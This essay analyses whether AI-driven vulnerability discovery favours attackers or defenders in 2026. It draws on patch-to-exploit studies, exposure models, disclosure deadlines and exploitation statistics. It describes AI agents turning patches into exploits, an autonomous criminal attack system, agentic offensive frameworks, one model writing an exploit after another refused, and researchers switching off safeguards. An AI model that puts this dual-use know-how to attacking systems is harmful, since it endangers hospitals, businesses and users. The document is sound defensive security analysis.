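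The attacker may need only one flaw. Rescorla cites Ross Anderson's argument that a large supply of hard-to-find flaws favors attackers, because finding one is easier than finding them all. In the model, if the attacker has found all 1,000 flaws, the defender must find and fix about 99.93 percent of them to have an even chance of leaving none. The defender has a better chance with smaller programs. If a program has ten flaws and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker has an 18 percent chance of keeping at least one unfixed flaw when each side finds 2 percent of them. That chance rises to 94 percent when each side finds half, then falls to 39 percent when each finds 95 percent.

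But many attacks depend on several flaws in a row. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, needed several exploits. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this an "OR-of-ANDs" pattern, in which any one path into a system is enough for the attacker, but every step on that path has to work. If a path needs three particular flaws and each has an independent 20 percent chance of surviving the defender's repairs, the whole path survives less than 1 percent of the time. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the number of alternative paths as well as the number of flaws.

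### From sparse to dense search

The rise and fall in the table is a version of what Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, called offense-defense scaling. They studied how the balance changes when both sides of a conflict invest more, using contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. In simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered vulnerabilities, growing investment favored offense when investment was low and defense when it was high.

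For cyberattacks, Murphy and Stone trace this to two facts: an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. When neither side has searched much, they have found few of the same flaws, so an attacker who searches more finds mostly new, usable ones. A defender who searches enough can in principle find them all. In the table, the attacker's stock of usable flaws grows from 20 to 250 as the chance of discovery rises from 0.02 to 0.5, then shrinks to 48 as the chance approaches 1.

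If this is right, the same AI system can help attackers in one period and defenders in a later one. The turning point at one half comes from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be used to estimate when the change will happen. The result also holds only if defenders increase their investment along with attackers. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies with old software and few security staff won't. For such a company, *d* and *f* stay close to zero while *a* rises, so the attacker's stock grows.

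Chauvin argues that AI is now moving software past the turning point. Until recently, skilled labor was so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined a small part of a huge body of code and rarely found the same flaws. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling. Fuzzing did not end it, because somebody has to set up the fuzzer for each program, much important software has little fuzzing coverage even on OSS-Fuzz, and fuzzers miss whole classes of flaws. An AI model can read almost any source code with little preparation, which makes dense sampling possible for the first time. If defenders eventually find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

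To judge how close this is, Chauvin relies largely on an informed guess that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and any tools people had already used, "probably found 70-80% of the severe vulnerabilities" in the code it reviewed. If so, fewer severe flaws remain undiscovered in that code than Mythos Preview has already found, so no later model can find as many there. With *a* and *d* both at 0.75 and full repair, an attacker would keep about 188 flaws out of 1,000, well below the peak. But finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and by November Anthropic had not even reported most of the model's candidates. Chauvin therefore expects difficulty in 2026 and 2027, before defense benefits in the long run.

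### Do stronger models find deeper flaws?

Chauvin, like Garfinkel and Dafoe, assumes a fixed supply of flaws. Someone could object that *N* is only the number of flaws that current tools can find, and that each stronger model adds more. Suppose Mythos Preview found 750 of 1,000 flaws and defenders fixed all 750. If only the other 250 remain for its successor to find, and attackers and defenders each find 80 percent of them, attackers can still use about 40 after defenders fix the ones they found. If the successor can also find 2,000 flaws of a kind that no earlier tool could detect, attackers can still use about 360. Each new generation of models would then begin with a period that favors offense.

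Chauvin considers this view reasonable but thinks it is probably wrong, for two reasons. First, nobody had searched most of the reviewed code for vulnerabilities before, so Mythos Preview found many flaws that earlier models would have found if anyone had run them. Second, although exploits can be very hard to write, most severe vulnerabilities are easy to spot for someone looking for them in the right code. The missing length check in the message program is an example. Once a model can reliably recognize such mistakes, using a more capable model adds little.

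The first of these reasons doesn't easily explain the Firefox results. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6. A larger search may account for some of the increase, but Opus 4.6 had already searched Firefox, so it can't be because nobody had looked. OpenBSD had been audited for even longer. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found there was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unnoticed through another two decades of scrutiny. It depended on two mistakes that were harmless separately, the kind of flaw one would expect a stronger searcher to find.

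The results from curl point the other way. By November, the maintainer of that heavily searched program had confirmed only six vulnerabilities from Anthropic's reports, all of low severity. If stronger models could always uncover a new layer of serious flaws, curl should have had one too, though Mythos Preview may not have been strong enough to find it.

The answer may also differ by type of flaw. Chauvin lists three likely exceptions to the rule that severe flaws are easy to spot. Use-after-free errors occur when a program keeps using memory it has already released. Race conditions depend on two operations happening in an unlucky order, so they may not be visible in any single stretch of code. Chauvin is least sure how far better models could go with weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, because finding them can require original mathematics. Use-after-free errors occur mainly in languages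 such as C and C++, which let programmers manage memory directly. The security executive Alex Stamos, quoted by the company DefenderMate, went further and said it was "quite possible" that no code in such languages is secure against superintelligent bug-finding machines. That is a conjecture about future systems, but much important software is written in these languages.

Somebody else could test Chauvin's estimate by searching the same code independently and checking how many of the flaws they find are already known. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Suppose Mythos Preview found 750 severe flaws and another searcher finds 400. If 300 of the 400 are already on Mythos Preview's list, it had probably found about 75 percent of the total, as Chauvin thinks. If only 100 are on the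 list, it had probably found about 25 percent, and the code contains some 3,000 severe flaws. A similar AI model would be a poor choice for the second search because it would tend to find and miss the same flaws, making the list look more complete than it is. Experienced human auditors would give a better estimate.

AI search also lets researchers measure effort, which Ozment and Schechter could not do. Anthropic knows what its search of OpenBSD cost, and could repeat it with the same model and budget after the developers have fixed every flaw the first search found. If the model then found far fewer flaws, a loss of interest could not explain the drop. Repeating the search with a stronger model at the same cost would show how many flaws the older model had been unable to find.

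## Can fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaw?

If the maintainers of the message program release their length check on Monday, most users may still be running the old version on Friday. Those users can be in more danger than before, because attackers can find the flaw by reading the patch.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

A fix can reveal the flaw it corrects, because anyone can compare the program's old and new versions. If the only difference is a line that rejects messages longer than 256 characters, a reader can guess that longer messages triggered the flaw. Open-source projects publish both versions as readable code. Microsoft ships Windows only as machine code, but specialists can compare that too, with more effort. Maintainers can't keep the fix secret, because every user's machine needs it.

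Attackers used to be slow to exploit patched flaws, which gave people time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. AI models shorten this delay because they are good at reading unfamiliar code and testing guesses about it.

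An AI model can sometimes find a flaw from only a hint. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes repairing a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers. Before the fix was public, Madhavapeddy gave AI models a rough description of the kind of problem to look for. Claude refused to help, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and Madhavapeddy's agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted the fix for public review, his website began to receive requests that matched the flaw. Automated scanners send similar requests to websites all the time, so the timing may be partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy also cites an older experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, and 7 percent without them.

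### Exploits built from patches in 2026

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how well AI models could turn patches into exploits. They used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The table shows how many of the flaws the two strongest models could trigger and how many they could fully exploit.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox flaws exploited | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows flaws exploited |
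|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

Firefox should be close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. But Mozilla publishes each fix in its source code before releasing the browser update, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix.

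These exploits were not complete attacks. The researchers had switched off Anthropic's safeguards, and they tested only the JavaScript engine rather than the whole browser. The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but they think writing the exploit was the step most limited by scarce expertise.

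The study also casts doubt on how organizations decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, so this doesn't show that those 13 ratings were wrong. But the model gained full control of the machine through one flaw rated "unlikely".

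In November 2026 Google's security researchers reported that criminals had automated the same process. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from prompting chatbots to running groups of AI agents. One such system, which the researchers called exploit_agent, was on a server its operator had left exposed. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watches widely used software for patches, works out what each one fixes, writes an exploit and launches it without a person directing the steps.

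The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites, so some break-ins had succeeded. Google did not disclose how many organizations the operator had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Other attackers seem to have had less success with AI. After the developers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, patched two serious flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

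### Counting exposed machines

A simple calculation shows how much faster exploits matter. Suppose 10,000 machines need a patch, and half of those still unpatched install it every *H* days. After *s* days, 10,000 × 2^(−*s*/*H*) machines remain unpatched. An exploit appears on day *t*, and from then on each unpatched machine adds one exposed machine-day per day. Adding these up over all later days gives:

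10,000 × 2^(−*t*/*H*) × *H* / ln 2

The part before *H* is the number of machines still unpatched when the exploit appears. The rest, *H* / ln 2 (about 1.44 × *H*), is the average time each stays exposed.

| Time for half the remaining machines to update | Exploit appears on day 30 | Exploit appears on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 216,000 machine-days | 423,000 machine-days |
| 7 days | 5,200 machine-days | 91,000 machine-days |

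With *H* at 30 days, exposure nearly doubles if an exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 30. Defenders could bring exposure back to its original level of 216,000 by cutting *H* to about 16 days, and cutting it to 7 days would reduce exposure below that level.

Attackers gain little from moving any faster after that. If the exploit appeared at the same moment as the patch, exposure with a 30-day *H* would rise only from 423,000 to 433,000. Defenders can still reduce exposure by updating faster, but organizations that already update quickly suffer the largest relative increase. With *H* at 7 days, exposure rises more than seventeenfold when exploits arrive on day 1, because these organizations used to finish most of their updates before any exploit existed. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that monthly releases and rollouts that take several weeks no longer provide enough protection.

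Each exposed machine-day is an opportunity for an attacker, but attackers may not use most of them. The calculation also optimistically assumes that every machine eventually updates.

### How long updates take

Even well-managed updates take days to install. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organization's computers, as an example of relatively fast practice. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of the machines and forces them to restart on day 11.

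Healthcare is far slower to patch software. Jen Roberts, an ARPA-H official, said in 2025 that the sector takes 491 days on average, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Roberts named regional hospital chains among the organizations with the worst problems, but the average covers the whole sector, and Roberts did not explain how it was measured.

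In the model, an average of 491 days corresponds to an *H* of about 340. An exploit on day 30 then produces about 4.6 million exposed machine-days, and one on day 1 produces about 4.9 million, or 6 percent more. Organizations this slow were already exposed to nearly every exploit, so earlier exploits add relatively little to their exposure. An increase in the number of exploits and attackers is a greater threat to them.

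Some devices hardly ever receive updates. Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance windows, software that only the vendor can change, or contracts that forbid interruptions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 machines never update and the rest have an *H* of 7 days. In the first year after a day-1 exploit, the 500 account for about 182,000 exposed machine-days, roughly twice as many as the other 9,500 together.

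Software libraries add another delay. Madhavapeddy points out that a company like Google can send fixes straight to users of its browser, while the maintainers of a library don't control the machines where it runs. A flaw in cohttp may remain in another product until its developers notice the new version and release their own update.

The number of patches has also risen sharply. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release of July 2026, then a record (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). In October it fixed 1,413 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Administrators usually install such fixes in bundles rather than one at a time. But a larger bundle changes more code, so it needs more testing before installation, and it gives attackers more flaws to choose from. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought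 in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found, an option few hospitals have. They also note that the pressure may ease, since in November Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked.

### Patches that break things

An organization could lower *H* by installing every patch immediately. Many wait because a patch can interrupt the service it protects, and testing takes time. In November 2026 several US officials said this was already happening on a large scale.

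Between November 12 and 17, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and others. The FAA outage grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to repairing the PHP flaws, after which some systems did "not come back up." Senator Mark Warner thought the disruptions in general were likely unintended results of efforts to make systems safer.

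There is little evidence of a general pattern of vulnerability patching causing outages. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine outages from that week and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching in only one, the NSA's. Workday had a problem with its backup site. The FAA's trouble began with work at a site in Arkansas, where crews were replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) quotes the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, who saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

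Hurried patching probably caused one of these outages and may have contributed to others. Even one such outage matters if it makes administrators more cautious. An agency that has just lost its internal network has reason to test the next patch for longer, and longer testing raises *H* at a time when exploits are arriving sooner. A hospital has a stronger reason to test longer because an interruption can delay treatment.

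### Organizations that adopt late

Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned about companies with old software and few security staff, which they call trailing-edge organizations and believe make up a large share of the economy. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

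According to Murphy and Stone, neglecting security has been a fairly reasonable bet. Skilled attackers were scarce and risked arrest, so most companies could expect not to be attacked. For example, a company with a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that costs it $500,000 expects to lose $5,000 a year, so spending $50,000 a year on prevention would waste money. But if AI makes attacks so cheap that the chance rises to 15 percent, the expected loss becomes $75,000 a year and the same spending is worthwhile.

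The company may not notice that the odds have changed. Murphy and Stone cite evidence that businesses tend to increase security spending only after a successful attack. They also point out that a company rarely pays for all the harm when customers' data leaks, so it may spend too little even if it estimates its own risk correctly.

Copying today's best defenders would not be enough either, because AI also lets attackers develop exploits earlier. In the calculation, a company that cuts its *H* from 30 days to 7 has 91,000 exposed machine-days if exploits appear on day 1, compared with 5,200 if they appear on day 30.

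Some defenses reach customers without any effort on their part. A small business that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider gets that provider's patches, and its phones may update themselves. Murphy and Stone accept this but note that such customers often also run their own software and equipment. Their argument is therefore stronger for a factory or hospital with specialized old machines than for an office that rents nearly everything.

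In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the security scholar Rebecca Slayton argued that nobody can say whether cyberspace as a whole favors offense, because each side's costs depend mainly on how skillfully particular organizations manage complicated technology. Slayton argued that attackers have often succeeded because defenders managed their systems badly and because the attackers had simpler goals. Stuxnet's creators had the difficult goal of damaging particular machines, and Slayton estimated that the attack very probably cost them much more than it cost Iran.

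Two hospitals can receive the same update on the same day and have very different values of *H*. One keeps a list of its machines, has a spare for testing the update, and has authorized someone to restart equipment at night. The other must first find out which machines run the software. An AI model that writes better patches helps the second hospital very little. AI could help with the list and the testing, but only if managers give it access to the equipment. Attackers differ in skill too. For example, one operator left exploit_agent on an exposed server.

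### Shorter disclosure deadlines

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time to write a patch under its coordinated disclosure policy. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new limits, which apply to flaws reported from January 1, 2027.

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
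| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The limit remains seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

Anthropic argues that two assumptions behind the 90-day limit no longer hold: that people write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It reports seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues that confidentiality matters much less now because attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws.

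Maintainers have been asking for more time. *Project Glasswing Update* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, which would fit well within 30 days. But this average can include only flaws that already have patches, and maintainers had by then patched only about a seventh of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The rest could take far longer.

Fixing a flaw is often easier than confirming it. Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, says in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. Reports rarely include a fix. Small projects also can't promise that anyone will be available. A commenter on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) points out that guaranteeing repairs by a set date requires a large enough team,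 and that paying a few volunteers doesn't create such a team.

A shorter disclosure deadline helps users only if it speeds up repairs often enough. Suppose a project would normally need 60 days to fix a flaw. Under a 90-day deadline, users are in danger between day 30 and day 60 only if an attacker has found the flaw independently, which has probability *p*. Under a 30-day deadline, the project either hurries and releases the patch by day 30, with probability *q*, or misses the deadline, and then every attacker can read about an unpatched flaw for 30 days. During that month, users are exposed for an average of 30 × *p* days under the longer deadline and 30 × (1 − *q*) days under the shorter one, so the shorter deadline is better only if *p* + *q* is greater than 1.

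To be worthwhile, the deadline has to speed up more than half of the slow repairs if attackers have independently found half of such flaws by day 30, and more than nine-tenths if they have found only a tenth. This calculation somewhat favors short deadlines because it treats one attacker with a secret as being as dangerous as thousands with a published description. But it also leaves out the benefit that publication lets users switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine.

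For a company with paid developers, *q* may well be high. It is probably much lower for volunteers, given how few of Anthropic's open-source reports have led to a known patch. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where possible and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. It will also negotiate an extension when a flaw is in hard-to-update software or requires a change to a technical standard. Its listed reasons for an extension don't include a shortage of maintainers, though that may be the most common cause of delay. In May Anthropic identified people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck, and a deadline does not increase that capacity.

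Other companies have put more emphasis on the maintainers' choices. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI published a five-stage plan in October that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process based on people and trust. GitHub and Microsoft tried reducing maintainers' work. In a pilot, they cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This filtering raises *q* without publishing anything early, so it should help whether or not attackers are finding the same flaws.

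### Defenses that work before a patch exists

Some defenses protect a machine even if nobody knows about the flaw. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important components to memory-safe languages such as Rust, which automatically check that data fits in the space available. If the message program were written in such a language, a message of 5,000 characters would make it stop or report an error instead of overwriting its memory. An attacker could then no longer use a forgotten length check to take over the machine.

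Memory safety removes a whole class of exploits, including those that attackers would otherwise derive from patches, but it does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Cohttp, for example, is written in OCaml, a memory-safe language, yet it had a flaw that let a specially written web address reach files outside the folder that the server was meant to share. Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language is also slow and can introduce new mistakes. Murphy and Stone mention a proposal to have AI translate such code automatically, but a trailing-edge organization would still have to install the translated version.

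Owners of existing code can add protections more cheaply. Xiao and colleagues name two:

- Control Flow Guard, a Windows feature, checks that certain jumps within a program lead to permitted places.
- A hardware shadow stack is a protected second copy of the addresses to which a program's functions return, so the processor can notice if an attacker changes the first copy.

As the ExploitGym results showed, standard defenses can stop most of a strong model's exploits, though not all of them.

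Isolation limits who can reach a vulnerable machine and what an intruder can do from there. A hospital that can't update an infusion pump can put it on a separate network where only one server can contact it. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to break into the server first. Murphy and Stone report that leading technology companies often go further and treat even machines inside their own networks as untrustworthy.

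In the exposure calculation, isolation multiplies the total by the share of unpatched machines that attackers can still reach. If that share is one-tenth, 423,000 exposed machine-days become about 42,000, fewer than the 91,000 left by cutting *H* from 30 days to 7. The reduction is the same however quickly an exploit appears, and it also applies to the 500 machines that never update. But the share is hard to keep low, because staff need to exchange data with the equipment and every permitted connection is a possible way in. Isolation is also difficult for a hospital that lacks a complete inventory of its machines.

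## Who has gained more so far, judging by real attacks?

By late 2026, investigators had seen attackers use few of the flaws that AI systems had found. But attacks carried out with AI were rising, mostly through weaknesses that people already knew about.

### What experts expected

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter et al., 2025) predicted that AI would favor attackers in the short term and defenders later. The National Academies reached a similar view in 2026. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, growing investment also favors attackers first and defenders later.

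Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a further reason in September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon argued an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender often gets no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, so defenders can't yet automate as freely as attackers.

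Other experts were less sure of the order. Withers thought the effect differs from tool to tool and that policy can shape it. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argued that AI will add to what needs defending. If he is right, defenders could fall behind even with tools as good as the attackers'. The second *International AI Safety Report* left open which side would benefit more. The NCSC's annual review, which Martin (2026) describes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. It adds that this advantage is "not a given" and requires investment.

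Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can test only the early part of these forecasts. If attackers are ahead now, we can't infer from that whether defenders will catch up.

### How often attackers use AI-found flaws

VulnCheck keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are cataloged flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. Garrity (2026) analyzes the list in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Garrity also combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from a research group at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery in these lists, or 1.3 percent. Only one of the 14 was among the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Project Glasswing.

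Garrity compares the 1.3 percent with a general rate of 1.4 percent and infers that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 percent is the 495 flaws of any age that VulnCheck first saw exploited in the half-year, divided by the number of flaws published in that half-year. The full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that many of the 495 were old.

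| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 148 | 29.9% |

Most AI-found flaws are probably recent, so comparing them with other recent flaws would be fairer. Garrity counts roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days. The 1.4 percent implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in that period, so the rate for new flaws was around 0.6 percent. By this measure, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as other recent flaws. This comparison is also rough, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than a month and the 1.3 percent is based on only 14 cases, which gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

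The 1,061 flaws also include only those that somebody reported. Any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret is missing from both lists. The 1.3 percent therefore shows how often attackers use flaws that defenders have found and published, but it doesn't measure how much attackers gain from their own searches. A low rate is good news for defenders, but it could mean either that patches arrived in time or that most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker.

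### Whether exploitation is speeding up

VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Other figures in the study suggest that attackers had not become much faster. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days was close to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent. The drop in the median must therefore have come mainly from flaws that attackers took more than a month to exploit.

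The median can also fall when no attacker has sped up. Suppose attackers first exploit half of their flaws 60 days after publication and the other half after 400 days. If the number of published flaws doubles, the 60-day group doubles two months later, but the 400-day group doesn't double until more than a year later. For most of the year in between, the median is 60 days. The number of new CVE entries did rise 45 percent from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent.

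Google's figures are more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The table combines figures from two accounts of the study, Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

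| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them, per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

Subtracting the zero-days leaves two or three exploited N-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026, so N-days account for most of the growth. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. The other seven months averaged about nine, only slightly above the 2025 level.

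One would expect growth in N-days if AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits. Google's researchers raise this possibility without claiming to have shown it. They wrote that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyze patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to discover new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The supply of N-days also grew, as monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

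Google's count rose by about 70 percent per month while VulnCheck's count of quickly exploited flaws hardly moved. The lists are very different. VulnCheck's has 495 flaws for six months, a third of them in content management systems, many in add-ons for the website software WordPress. Google's has 141 for eight months. If attackers had moved from minor flaws to more serious ones, Google's shorter list could grow while VulnCheck's stayed level. The fourfold rise in the monthly number of high-risk flaws is consistent with that shift. VulnCheck's study also ended before the August surge.

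Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the probable AI finds allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a machine from elsewhere, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google rated 58 percent of the probable AI finds medium-risk and 39 percent low-risk, compared with 28 and 69 percent of the others, which leaves about 3 percent of each group in the higher grades. Google thinks the difference is largely because researchers usually point their AI agents at important systems.

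One of the AI-found flaws shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let a stranger run commands on the server. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of the flaw's publication and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. As in Rescorla's argument, whether publication did harm depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

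Some evidence also supports Lohn's expectation that AI would add to what needs defending. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, about half of them in tools for coordinating AI agents. It had confirmed attacks on only a handful. VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products.

### Attackers caught using AI

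In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to The Next Web, the exploit was a script that got around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. A criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google found the flaw first and worked with the developer to patch it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

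Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The published evidence is mostly about who wrote the exploit. The script contained a made-up severity score, tutorial-style explanations and textbook formatting. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the code. This was the first such exploit that anyone recognized, but there may have been earlier ones, since a more careful criminal would have deleted the comments.

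AI companies can see more of what attackers do, at least on their own services. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Preparation, such as writing malicious software, was the most common use of AI, found in 560 accounts (67.3 percent). Only 54 (6.5 percent) used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network, which is called lateral movement.

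Anthropic's scoring system rated 33 percent of the accounts medium-risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the second. Over the same year, the use of AI to write deceptive emails fell, and its use to find valid accounts inside a network rose. AI also seems to have narrowed the gap between novices and experts. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is no longer much help in identifying dangerous users. Anthropic found that a better sign of the most dangerous users was whether they had built software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

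This is evidence that attackers' use of AI became more ambitious, but not that they succeeded more often, since the study doesn't report how many of them broke into anything. The study also covers only the 832 banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. If Anthropic's investigators became better at documenting serious cases, the share rated medium-risk or higher would have risen even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in the data.

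### The rise in autumn 2026

Martin wrote in late September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On November 3, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation grow as fast as the number of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* blames what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models plan and carry out a break-in. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), developers originally designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organization pays people to attack its own systems. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with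 commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent framework, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

The frameworks are a clear case of a defensive tool that works equally well for attackers. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, but they searched more thoroughly than people, learned quickly from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

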